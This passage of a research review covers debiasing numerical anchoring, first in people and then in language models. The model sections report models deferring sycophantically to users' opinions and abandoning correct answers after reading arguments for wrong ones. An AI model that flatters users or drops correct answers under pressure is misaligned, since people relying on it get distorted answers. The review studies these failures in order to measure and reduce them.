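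The second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues gave a different result for supporting reasons. They told 31 students that the anchors, 20 and 80 per cent, were random, and asked about the prospects of two German politicians. Some students listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and others listed none. Estimates moved in the direction of the arguments, whether or not they agreed with the anchor. Chapman and Johnson had asked for only one reason, which the students may already have had in mind, whereas listing three probably required them to think of new ones.

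Without arguments, estimates were 0.76 standard deviations higher after the high anchor than after the low one. With three arguments against the anchor, they were 0.38 standard deviations *lower* after the high anchor. These figures come from groups of 10 or 11 students, so the reversal may be due to chance. But if arguments simply shift estimates away from the anchor, overcorrection is a real risk, because the shift may be larger than the anchor's effect.

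### Larger tests with managers and buyers

The strongest evidence comes from *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020), which tested the method online with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. In one task, participants set the maximum number of working days for answering citizens' emails, after considering either 2 or 90 days. In the other, they rated an employee out of 100, knowing that last year's rating was either 51 or 91. Before answering, half of the participants had to give two reasons why the anchor might be too low or too high.

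The reasons changed the average answer in the expected direction after all four anchors. For the email deadline, the average rose from 3.7 to 5.2 days after the low anchor and fell from 23.7 to 19.0 days after the high anchor, so the gap between them shrank by about a third. For the rating, the average rose from 69.7 to 71.7 after the low anchor and fell from 88.2 to 81.6 after the high anchor, so the gap shrank by nearly half.

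In an exploratory analysis, giving reasons against 90 days lowered the employees' average deadline from 25.8 to 19.5 days but barely changed the managers' average, which was already 18.8 days. Managers may have known more about normal deadlines and so had less bias to correct.

An employee's previous rating is also an informative anchor. Someone who did well last year is more likely to do well this year, so an index of 0 would be the wrong target for that task. Mussweiler and colleagues warn that considering the opposite can make a good judgement worse if people correct for a bias they do not have.

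The results are less clear in Wong (2024), *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*. Wong asked 406 people who had experience evaluating suppliers to score a supplier's cost, quality, service and delivery on a nine-point scale. Everyone saw the same information about current performance, but last year's cost score was either 2 or 8. Participants in the groups that considered the opposite gave two reasons why the old score was too low or too high.

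After the high anchor, giving reasons lowered the cost and quality scores by about 0.3 standard deviations each. Service and delivery scores did not change significantly, and neither did any score after the low anchor. The two reductions are doubtful because Wong used one-sided tests, and neither would be significant in a two-sided test. The debiasing methods also did not significantly change the anchor's effect on cost scores.

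The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups changed more for participants' willingness to use the supplier again, falling from 13.4 points without reasons to 2.3 with them. Without reasons, willingness was 73.5 per cent after the high anchor and 60.1 per cent after the low one. With reasons, it was 68.2 and 65.9 per cent.

The table converts the main results into anchoring indices, using means or regression slopes instead of medians.

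| Judgement | Index without reasons | Index with reasons | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a car | 0.47 | 0.16 | 33% |
| Chance of sending troops | 0.60 | 0.15 | 26% |
| Chance of a Republican win | 0.31 | 0.11 | 35% |
| Deadline for emails | 0.23 | 0.16 | 69% |
| Employee's rating | 0.46 | 0.25 | 53% |
| Supplier's cost score | 0.27 | 0.17 | 61% |

The first three experiments are the oldest and smallest. They also show the largest reductions, which publication bias may have inflated. The figures from Nagtegaal and colleagues are much more precise. Their means and standard deviations imply 95 per cent intervals of roughly 58 to 82 per cent for the deadline and 45 to 62 per cent for the rating.

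Two broader analyses support the conclusion that anchoring can be reduced. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found smaller effects in studies that used a debiasing method, and *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found a reduction when it tested debiasing directly.

### Why does considering the opposite work?

Mussweiler and colleagues attribute the method's effect to selective accessibility, the idea that an anchor makes people think mainly of facts that support it. Asking for reasons against the anchor should then bring the missing facts to mind. In the car experiment, experts who gave more arguments against 5,000 marks also gave lower estimates (a correlation of −0.39, just short of significance). The arguments may not have lowered the estimates, because an expert who already had a low opinion of the car would find more to say against a high price. The number of arguments was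 not clearly related to estimates after the low anchor.

People might instead compromise between two suggestions without recalling any new facts. Asking them why a price is too high implies that the right price is lower. Suppose an expert was inclined to say 3,563 marks and took the friend's remark to mean about 2,700. Halfway between the two is about 3,130, which is the average the experts actually gave.

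A third possibility is that the method makes people less certain. Axt and To (2024) list this as a suggested mechanism in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1980 that people became less confident in an answer after listing reasons against it. But greater uncertainty weakens anchoring only if it is about the anchor. The precision formula gives an index of 0.50 for someone who trusts the anchor and their own knowledge equally. Halving the anchor's precision lowers the index to 0.33, while halving the precision of their own knowledge raises it to 0.67.

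Mussweiler and colleagues also considered whether politeness could explain the result. A mechanic may not want to tell a customer that his car is worth much less than he thinks, and the friend's remark makes it easier to say so. However, the request also raised estimates after the low anchor, although a customer is unlikely to take offence at hearing that his car is worth more. Politeness also can't easily explain why arguments moved estimates when the anchors were supposedly random.

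An experiment could separate the three main explanations by giving people a high anchor and then one of the following:

- **An opinion without reasons.** They hear only that somebody thinks the anchor is too high. If people split the difference, this should work about as well as the full method.
- **Facts without an opinion.** They read facts that point to a lower value, with no comment on the anchor. If missing facts are the cause, this should work best.
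- **Doubt without a direction.** They learn that the source of the anchor is often wrong, but not whether its figures tend to be too high or too low. If doubt about the anchor is the cause, this should be enough.

Doubt can reduce the anchor's weight to zero but can't make it negative. If overcorrection like that seen with the German politicians could be repeated, it would show that something besides doubt was also involved.

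The direction of the reasons could matter because the reasons help people recall facts, but it could also matter because people split the difference. The method's success is therefore weak evidence for selective accessibility, and *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* concludes that its overall results fit adjustment or random noise better than selective accessibility.

### Warnings, payment and accountability

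Warning people about anchoring does little to reduce it. Wilson and colleagues told people that an anchor might affect their answers, and even in which direction, but this didn't reduce the effect. Chapman and Johnson report that in 1981 Quattrone and colleagues gave people a practice question about whether January has more or less than 83 days, with a hint not to let such numbers influence their answers. This reduced anchoring somewhat, but only for extreme anchors.

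Warnings also seem unreliable for anchors that people come up with themselves. Norris found no consistent benefit, and FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two attempts to replicate Epley and Gilovich's later work, one that failed and one with mixed results. A warning may fail because people do not know how much to correct. Considering the opposite gives them a specific task, although they can still correct too much or too little.

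Paying people for accuracy has little or no effect on anchoring in most direct tests. In *Anchoring in economics*, Maniadis describes a meta-analysis of 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for something, in which financial incentives also made no discernible difference.

Accountability, or expecting others to judge one's answer, may reduce anchoring when people can work out the answer. Kruglanski and Freund found in 1983 that people who were worried about being evaluated anchored less on a task that involved combining probabilities, where extra effort could lead to the correct answer. Extra effort cannot do this in the usual anchoring experiment, and posting people's scores in public reduced anchoring there by an amount that was not statistically significant.

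Nagtegaal and colleagues cite research in which politicians were worse at making informed decisions when they had to justify them. They also note that writing down reasons may make people feel accountable, which could explain some of the reduction in anchoring in their own experiment.

### Alternatives, averaging and training

People can consider several possible answers instead of arguing against one number. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* reports that drawing attention to alternative outcomes reduces several biases, but this is only indirect evidence about anchoring.

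Asking people for many reasons why they might be wrong can work less well than asking for a few. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it would happen. Asking for two reasons reduced the bias, but asking for ten did not. People who struggle to think of more reasons may conclude that their original view was right. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for only two reasons because people in their preliminary interviews found a third much harder to think of.

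Wong tested a related method called mental mapping, adapted from *Variations on anchoring*. Before seeing the old score, participants imagined the best possible supplier, which would deserve a 9, and the worst, which would deserve a 1. This raised cost scores from 4.6 to 5.0 after the low anchor but did not lower them after the high anchor, so about 74 per cent of the gap between the two remained.

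Making a second estimate and averaging it with the first can cancel some random error, but it removes anchoring only if the second estimate is less anchored:

index of the average = (index of first estimate + index of second estimate) ÷ 2

If both estimates have an index of 0.46, so does their average. If considering the opposite before the second estimate lowered its index to 0.25, as in the employee-rating task, the average would have an index of about 0.36. Using the second estimate alone would then reduce anchoring more, because averaging keeps only half of the improvement. But the second estimate could still be less accurate than the average if it overcorrected.

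Training has produced mixed results. Axt and To describe a programme that led people into a bias, showed them how biased they had been, and explained the bias in expert videos. It reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and anchoring also fell in a follow-up. But a briefer educational intervention for public employees, cited by Nagtegaal and colleagues, did not overcome anchoring. It is also unclear how well people apply such lessons to unfamiliar problems.

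### How much anchoring remains

The table ranks the methods by the evidence that they reduce anchoring.

| Method | Anchoring that remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | 53 to 69% in the largest experiment, 26 to 35% in small early ones | Good |
| Training | Less than before in one programme, no clear change in another | Mixed |
| Mental mapping | About 74%, with an effect only on low anchors | Weak; one experiment |
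| Accountability | Less on problems people can work out, otherwise nearly all | Weak |
| Considering several alternatives | No reliable figure | Indirect; mostly other biases |
| Second estimate and averaging | Midway between the two estimates' indices | Arithmetic |
| Warnings | Nearly all | Good evidence of little effect |
| Payment for accuracy | Nearly all | Good evidence of little effect |

Considering the opposite would therefore work as well on a language model as it does on people if it reduced the model's anchoring by a third to a half. Eliminating the anchoring would be a far better result than people achieve, provided the model still used anchors that contain useful information.

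## Do human debiasing methods work on language models?

The debiasing method that works best in people is considering the opposite, but nobody seems to have cleanly tested whether it reduces numerical anchoring in language models. In the closest experiment, which tested deference to users' opinions, a version of the method removed most of the deference in most models. Warnings and instructions to ignore a number mostly fail on models, as they do on people. Few of the experiments measured accuracy, so some methods that made models less deferential may also have made their answers less accurate.

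### Considering the opposite

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked six models yes-or-no questions from debate websites, such as whether video games make children smarter. After each question they added a remark that the claim might be, probably was or certainly was the case, or the same remark in the negative. They compared how often a model answered yes after the two opposite remarks:

deference score = log₁₀(share of yes answers after a remark favouring yes ÷ share of yes answers after a remark favouring no)

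A score of 0 means the remark made no difference. A score of 1 means the model answered yes ten times as often after the favourable remark, and a negative score means it tended to contradict the user.

The debiasing prompt contained ten worked examples, each with five steps. The model first stated what the user's remark suggested, then what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. It then answered from general knowledge, answered again while ignoring the user, and gave a final answer. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's score after the most confident remarks fell from 1.40 to 0.02. "Yes" had been 25 times as common after the favourable remark as after the unfavourable one, and became about equally common after both. Llama 4 Scout's score with the prompt was 0.06.

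Gemma 3 4B, however, still had a score of 0.37 after confident remarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict confident users, ended at −0.37, meaning that it answered "yes" less than half as often when the user favoured that answer. Haiku's result resembles the overcorrection that three arguments against an anchor seemed to produce in people.

For most of the models, this reduction is larger than the one considering the opposite produces in people. But the prompt also included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and it let the models write out their reasoning, whereas without the prompt they had to answer in a single word. Any of these changes could have produced the improvement. In the second step, the models imagined a different anchor, whereas people using the human method give reasons why the anchor is wrong.

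Accuracy is unknown because the debate questions have no agreed answers. Bhalla and Gligorić found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to factual evidence for or against a claim when it used the five steps, so at least that model was not simply ignoring what users wrote.

A simpler approach is to ask a model whether it could be wrong. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) this in three cases. In the first, the model had matched words such as "home" and "office" with the names Sara and John along stereotyped lines. In the second, it had answered a medical question about an organ that doesn't exist. In the third, it had described the "too much choice" effect without mentioning a meta-analysis that put the average effect at about zero. Each time, the model raised the problem when asked, and more than ten repetitions of each case gave similar results.

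Hills did not measure anchoring. None of the cases involved a numerical anchor, and Hills does not report how many answers changed or became correct. All three cases also began with a flawed answer, so they can't show whether the model would have challenged a good answer just as readily.

Many models give up correct answers when they read an argument for a wrong one, even an argument they wrote themselves. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) told seven models to argue for wrong options on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In a new session, each model answered the same questions normally. When it answered correctly, the researchers showed it the argument it had written, without saying who wrote it, and asked again.

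The models then abandoned their correct answers in 17.5 to 97.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The rate for GPT-5.1 was 23.4 per cent, rising to 30.4 per cent when the prompt revealed that GPT-5.1 had written the argument. Argument length made little difference on average, with rates of 48.4 per cent for one-sentence arguments and 50.2 per cent for ten-sentence ones.

This differs from considering the opposite, because the researchers chose the wrong answer that the model had to defend. They also tested only questions the model had answered correctly, so the results do not show how many wrong answers an opposing argument might have corrected. All the models ran with their reasoning modes off, which may have made them easier to persuade. Even so, the losses are large enough that any test of considering the opposite on models should also measure accuracy.

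### Warnings and instructions to ignore the cue

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* contains the most detailed test of such instructions on numerical questions. It was published in a journal in 2026 but used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which date from 2023 and 2024. Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun took twelve questions from Yasseri and Reher's prediction game that came with a forecast attributed to a member of the game's staff. One asked for the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon, with a forecast of either 60 or 76 degrees Fahrenheit.

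They collected 30 answers to each question after each forecast and tried four ways of reducing the effect:

- They asked for step-by-step reasoning.
- They asked the model to state the principles behind its answer first.
- They said that the hints included an expert's answer and told the model to ignore it.
- They had the model reflect on its reasoning and correct it.

The table gives the anchoring index for each method, calculated from the average answers to each question and then averaged over the twelve questions.

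| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the expert | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflection | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the methods made a worthwhile difference. The most striking failure was the instruction to ignore the expert. Without it, a model could reasonably treat a staff member's forecast as informative, but with it the correct index was 0. However, the prompt also included an instruction to base the guess on the information provided, which somewhat contradicted the instruction to ignore the expert. Lou and Sun did not compare the answers with what happened, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. They also describe an earlier study by Jeremy Nguyen, in which neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the previous conversation consistently reduced anchoring on five financial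 questions.

Warnings have had mixed results when one model grades another's work. Kapetanovic and colleagues told a judge model to disregard the earlier score in its prompt, and separately asked it to reason step by step. Neither instruction reduced the fall in scores on the combination of model and text they tested. The warning did limit the loss of accuracy on the marketing messages, where the cue was an older model's label instead of a score. They also cite Sumita and colleagues, who studied six cognitive biases and found that making models aware of a bias was an effective remedy.

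A warning can also make things worse. In one condition of their experiment, Bhalla and Gligorić told models not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. Llama 4 Scout became more deferential, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 became more likely to contradict the user. The instruction helped least after the most confident remarks, which already had the strongest influence.

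In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, having models restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring by only about 9 per cent, and two of the seven models showed no reduction. The questions were management decisions scored only for bias, so this test did not measure accuracy either.

BiasBuster, a 2024 framework by Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues, has the model rewrite a prompt to remove the parts likely to cause bias. This in effect removes the cue, so its success would not show that a model can avoid being biased by a cue left in the prompt.

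### Step-by-step reasoning and second thoughts

Huang and colleagues tried several prompts on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the first, they told the model to "interpret the question carefully and think cautiously". In another, they added a relevant fact, such as the number of households in the United Kingdom for a question about how much plastic packaging those households throw away. In a third, they asked the model to rethink its answer and give a more accurate one.

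The last prompt added a second phase after the ordinary conversation. It instructed the model to set its own criteria before accepting any reference value and to ask itself, "How would I assess this if no reference value is provided?" The model reasoned briefly and then gave a new answer. This method is closer to making an independent estimate than to listing reasons against the anchor, although the anchor was still in the context.

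| Method | Llama, two-step index | Llama, one-step relative error | Qwen, two-step index | Qwen, one-step relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Think carefully | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Relevant fact | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Rethink the answer | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Own criteria first | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Setting criteria first reduced the two-step anchoring index by 23 per cent in Llama and 26 per cent in Qwen. These reductions are somewhat smaller than in the largest human experiment, where considering the opposite reduced anchoring by 31 to 47 per cent. A second attempt alone cannot explain Qwen's reduction, because simply rethinking the answer raised its index from 0.46 to 0.56.

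The two-phase prompt did not reduce Qwen's anchoring to stray numbers. With the prompt, the share of one-step questions counted as anchored rose from 35 to 50 per cent. This may be because the prompt mentions a "reference value", which could lead a model to treat an unrelated number as one.

It is surprising that adding a fact failed, because giving people information about a subject reduced their anchoring. The facts given to the models may have been less useful, and they could contain numbers of their own. In the packaging example, the model had to combine the figure of 27.8 million households with a guess about each household's waste. The result of such a calculation can vary a lot from one answer to the next, and the relative error includes this random variation as well as movement towards the anchor.

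Huang and colleagues do not report whether any of the prompts brought answers closer to the truth. Many of the changes are also small, and with 60 two-step questions, a single question accounts for 1.7 percentage points of the anchored share. Pagliaro found that wording often matters more than chance variation, so one prompt can't represent every way of asking a model to think again.

Reasoning helps more clearly when the cue is an opinion about a question with a right answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) describes a test in which the user first said they really liked a particular wrong option. Models chose that option consistently less often when asked to reason step by step. This probably improved accuracy, though a model could have switched to a different wrong answer.

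Reasoning helped less consistently when the user objected after the model had answered, by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" It made some models less likely to change their answers and had little effect on others. On subjective questions, it tended to make models change their answers more often. A model can use a written explanation to justify a new answer as easily as to defend its old one.

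Instructions to reconsider often combine an expression of doubt with a request to check. *DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2026) separated the two using 6,400 computer-generated puzzles with exact answers. Six small models attempted each puzzle with self-doubt in the prompt, with an instruction to check, with both, and with neither. Adding self-doubt to the checking instruction raised accuracy in three models and lowered it in the other three, with changes ranging from −1.43 to +2.59 percentage points.

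Some of the losses may have come from longer answers. Ahuja and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model ran out of space before finishing it. When Llama 3.1 8B was not asked to show its reasoning, this happened in 4.8 per cent of answers with the checking instruction and 10.1 per cent when self-doubt was added. The puzzles contained no cues, so the experiment did not measure deference. But the results suggest that if "You may be wrong, so check your answer" helps a model, the benefit may come entirely from the request to check.

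### Showing hints from both sides

In Lou and Sun's experiment, showing GPT-4 both the high and the low forecast, instead of trying to weaken the effect of just one, worked well on at least some questions. On eight of the twelve questions, the two forecasts moved GPT-4's answer in opposite directions, and when it saw both, it gave almost the same answer as when it saw neither.

On one question, GPT-4 answered 10.0 without a forecast. With step-by-step reasoning and only one of the two forecasts, it answered 13.5 or 8.7, depending on the forecast. With both forecasts, it answered 10.1. On the other four questions, however, both forecasts moved the answer in the same direction. For example, one answer rose from 16 without a forecast to 19.5 or 22.8 with one forecast and 22 with both.

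The model may therefore have been as suggestible as before, with two influences that happened to cancel out. Averaging two forecasts gives a similar result without any resistance to either:

remaining shift = (shift from high forecast + shift from low forecast) ÷ 2

If one forecast raises an answer by 4 and the other lowers it by 4, the remaining shift is 0. If both raise the answer, one by 4 and the other by 6, the remaining shift is 5. The method therefore requires hints on both sides of the unanchored answer, but a user may not know what that answer is.

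Lou and Sun judged success by how close the model's answer was to the one it gave without seeing a forecast, which may itself have been wrong. If both forecasters had information the model lacked, moving towards their forecasts would have improved its prediction.

### Several estimates instead of one

Hills describes work by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig in which averaging two estimates helped people much more when they first considered how the initial one might be wrong. Jhang tested a shortcut for models in which the model gave five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely it was. The weights had to add up to 1, and the software used them to calculate a weighted average.

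In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul lorry and belongs to a local birdwatching club. It answered 2 per cent when asked for a single figure. When asked for five, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent, and their weighted average of 1.925 per cent was almost the same as its single answer.

Qwen3-8B's average index for anchoring on random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. Qwen3-8B's drop would leave 36 per cent of the effect, close to the best human results. But both changes describe only this sample, and the single-estimate indices were too imprecise for either change to be good evidence of a real effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no significant change in the formal test, but its index was already close to 0, so there was little anchoring to reduce.

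On other tasks, asking for five estimates often made errors larger. In one task, Jhang told models that an event had happened and asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100 per cent. With five estimates, gpt-oss-120b's average error was 10.7 percentage points larger, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 4.2 points smaller. A model that gives five different percentages on this task will be wrong, because they can't average 100. On problems that required combining a test result with a base rate, asking for five estimates raised the average error by about 1.0 point for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B.

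Five estimates also reduced the influence of an informed adviser on gpt-oss-120b and on both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the advice is.

A small pilot by Jhang is one of the few tests that measured both anchoring and accuracy. Models saw an irrelevant high or low number, then combined percentages from two groups and answered on a scale from 0 to 13. With high anchors, asking for several estimates lowered GPT-4o-mini's average error from 11.1 to 5.1 percentage points and Qwen3-8B's from 11.1 to 6.4. Errors after low anchors also fell. The result is promising but needs a larger test, because there were only four problems per condition and the unusual scale may have contributed.

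The order of the estimates may matter too. On four other probability problems, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 points when it gave one estimate and 19.3 when it gave five in any order. The error was 7.3 when it gave a single answer first and then listed five in ascending order.

### Why a method can fail to transfer

A request to reconsider is itself a cue to change the answer, in experiments on people as well as on models. The problem may be worse in some models, since Gemma overreacted when another model disagreed with it. An apparent debiasing effect could therefore be deference to the person giving the instruction.

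Even a neutral request can change the answers. In a later experiment, Jhang found that asking for weights raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only 0.05 points, so almost all of the increase came from asking for the weights, which changed the estimates.

Several estimates in one reply are also not like the opinions of several people. Each new estimate depends on the ones before it, because the model can see them all. If every estimate has the same variance (the square of the standard deviation) and every pair has the same correlation, a plain average has the following variance:

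variance of average = variance of one estimate × [1 + (number of estimates − 1) × correlation] ÷ number of estimates

Averaging five independent estimates reduces the variance to 0.20 of that of a single estimate, and the typical random error by 55 per cent. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.84 and the typical random error by 8 per cent. Averaging does not remove anchoring that all the estimates share, which is also true of people's second estimates.

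Considering the opposite may also help models less than it helps people. If it helps people by bringing neglected facts to mind, it should help most with quantities they partly know. The anchor had no effect on Bose's model for most known facts, so there was little to correct. On invented items, the model had no facts to retrieve, and any reasons it gave would also have been invented. Most of the possible benefit is for quantities a model partly knows, where there are few measurements.

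The most serious problem is that a debiasing method can make a model less accurate as well as less deferential. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and an adviser can answer 80, with independent errors. When they disagree, the model normally adopts the adviser's answer three times out of four, but only one time out of four after considering the opposite.

| Who is right | Questions | Model's correct answers before | Model's correct answers after |
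|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Only the model | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Only the adviser | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 65 |

Deference has fallen by two thirds, and the model has kept six more of its own correct answers. But it has also rejected 16 good suggestions it would otherwise have accepted, so its accuracy has dropped by ten percentage points. If arguing against the adviser also made the model abandon six of the 48 answers that both had right, it would score 59, slightly worse than with no adviser.

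If the adviser were usually wrong, the same change in deference would improve accuracy. A method that makes a model resist all cues equally can therefore help or harm, depending on the setting. A better goal is to reduce deference to bad cues more than to good ones.

The anchoring index can also improve while the estimates get worse. If the right answer is 100, a model that outputs 110 after an anchor of 150 and 90 after an anchor of 50 has an index of 0.20 and an average error of 10. If a debiasing prompt changes both outputs to 130, the index falls to 0 but the average error rises to 30.

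### An experiment that would settle the question

A proper test of transfer would give people and several current models the same two-step questions, using half-known facts and invented items. Half of the anchors would be random. The rest would come from a source with a stated accuracy, so that researchers could calculate how far an answer should move. Both groups would first see the anchor and then one of these instructions:

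| Instruction | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Give an estimate | Measures ordinary anchoring |
| Check your thinking, then give an estimate | Measures the benefit of extra thought |
| Give two reasons why the number may be wrong | Tests considering the opposite without suggesting a direction |
| Give two reasons why the number is too high (or too low), in the correct direction | Repeats the usual human method |
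| The same, in the wrong direction | Shows whether estimates simply follow the request |
| Give two reasons why the number may be right | Shows whether any reasons would do |

Another group would see no anchor, give an estimate, and then list two reasons why that estimate might be wrong before answering again. This would show how often the method makes people and models abandon good answers when there is no anchor to correct for. For every condition, the researchers would report the anchoring index, the average error, and how many answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For invented items, which have no true answer, they could report only the index.

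The method would transfer to models if it reduced their anchoring about as much as it did people's in the largest human experiment, and more than the instruction to check did. It should also not increase errors on the factual questions, and it should reduce the influence of random numbers more than that of reliable sources. If estimates moved just as far when the request pointed in the wrong direction, the request would be acting as a second anchor.

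The number of questions would matter more than the number of answers to each, because a thousand answers to ten questions still cover only ten questions. Each instruction would also need several wordings.

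## What can be done for a model that cannot be done for a person?

The surest way to stop an anchor from influencing a language model is to ask the question again in a new context without the anchor. Nobody can do this for a person who has already seen the number. Developers can also give a model opposite anchors in separate contexts, train it to answer as if a cue were absent, or change its internal activations while it answers. Each of these can also make a model ignore cues that contain good evidence.

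### Removing the cue

People are bad at working out what they would have thought without a piece of information, even when researchers pay them to try. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that models are bad at it too, but that a model can ask a copy of itself. This method, self-blinding, has three steps:

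1. The model receives a question containing information that might bias it.
2. It sends a version without that information to a fresh copy of itself.
3. It reads the copy's answer and then gives its own.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and GPT-4.1, a larger commercial one. The first set of questions described 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each came in eight versions, with different combinations of race and gender, and in a blind version that mentioned neither. The researchers measured each answer on a logarithmic scale:

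answer = ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")

A difference of 1 on this scale multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from those the same model gave to the blind version.

| What the prompt added | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
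| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A rewritten question without them, in the same context | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, but every one moved the answers further from the blind answers. Even the rewritten question failed while the original was still in the context. With a blinded copy's answer in the context, the models' answers were closer to the blind answers than with no instruction, and no significant differences between groups remained.

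The researchers wrote the blinded questions for that test themselves. The models were less reliable when they had to write their own. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy of itself in only 24 per cent of cases, and Qwen did so in 30 per cent. Gendered pronouns remained in 33 per cent of GPT-4.1's messages to its copy and 78 per cent of Qwen's.

The second set of questions tested sycophancy with 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about cleaning. Every prompt contained both sides' accounts, and only the labels showed which side was the user's. Switching the labels moved the models' preferences in the user's favour, by 9.34 on the logarithmic scale for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen. An instruction not to be sycophantic left Qwen's bias above 11 and turned GPT-4.1's into a bias of 5.94 against the user.

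The bias fell much more when the model saw the answer of a copy that had not been told which side was the user's, but some remained. GPT-4.1 agreed with the copy 83 per cent of the time when the copy favoured the user and 76 per cent when it did not. Christian and Mazor interpret this gap as knowing sycophancy. A simpler explanation is that the context of the model making the final decision still showed which side was the user's. Software could avoid the problem by using the copy's answer directly.

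Removing the cue should also work for numerical anchors, though these experiments did not test them. The difficulty is finding everything to remove. A sentence about a slot machine is easy to delete, but a cue can also be spread across a whole text, as when a user's choice of words reveals their opinion (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*).

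Removing a cue is harmless if it is a random number, but a mistake if it carries real evidence. Suppose the errors in a model's own estimate and in a source's figure are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 10 units. The error in the average of the two has a standard deviation of about 7, so deleting the source's figure makes the typical error about 41 per cent larger.

### Balancing a high anchor with a low one

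Some cues can't be removed. For example, a prompt that describes two sides of a dispute has to put one of them first, and the order may affect the answer. Christian and Mazor therefore presented each dispute in both orders, in separate contexts, and averaged the results.

The same method can reduce anchoring. As with the paired forecasts in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, the two shifts cancel completely only if they are equal and opposite. Suppose a model would answer 100 without an anchor, and the researchers use anchors of 60 and 140. If the model moves 50 per cent of the way to the high anchor and only 20 per cent of the way to the low one, it answers 120 and 92, which average 106:

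remaining error = (0.5 × 40 − 0.2 × 40) ÷ 2 = 6

That is much less than the 20-unit shift from the high anchor, but only slightly less than the 8-unit shift from the low one. Anchors at unequal distances from the model's original estimate cause the same problem. If the model moves 40 per cent of the way from 100 to anchors of 60 and 200, its two answers average 112.

Measurements in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* show how much error might remain after balancing. The two middle columns of the table show how far a slot machine's number moved the models' average estimates, as a percentage of the range of answer options, and the last column shows their average.

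| Model | After low anchor | After high anchor | Left after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −11.2 | +13.4 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −14.1 | +20.2 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −3.5 | +4.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −6.3 | +2.3 | −2.0 |

Balancing would have removed most of the average shift, though in the instruction-tuned Llama model the remaining error is nearly as large as the effect of the high anchor alone. Results for single questions would be less reliable, because the low anchor lowered the estimate and the high anchor raised it on only 66 per cent of questions in instruction-tuned Qwen and 58 per cent in instruction-tuned Llama.

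Balancing also has little use when the anchor can be left out of the question, because there is then no anchoring error to correct. It can do harm when the anchor is informative. If a reliable source gives a figure of 140, inventing an opposite figure of 60 cancels the evidence.

### Training a model to ignore cues

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a prompt with a cue as it would answer the same prompt without one. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the basic version:

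1. The model answers a question that contains no cue.
2. Developers add a cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen option is right.
3. They train the model to give its original answer to the new prompt.

Developers can train a model to answer consistently with and without a cue, even if they do not know the right answer. In GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, this training removed 86 per cent of the effect of suggested answers and 37 per cent of the average effect of eight other kinds of cue. Extra training without any cues removed 12 per cent of that average effect, so consistency was not responsible for all of the improvement.

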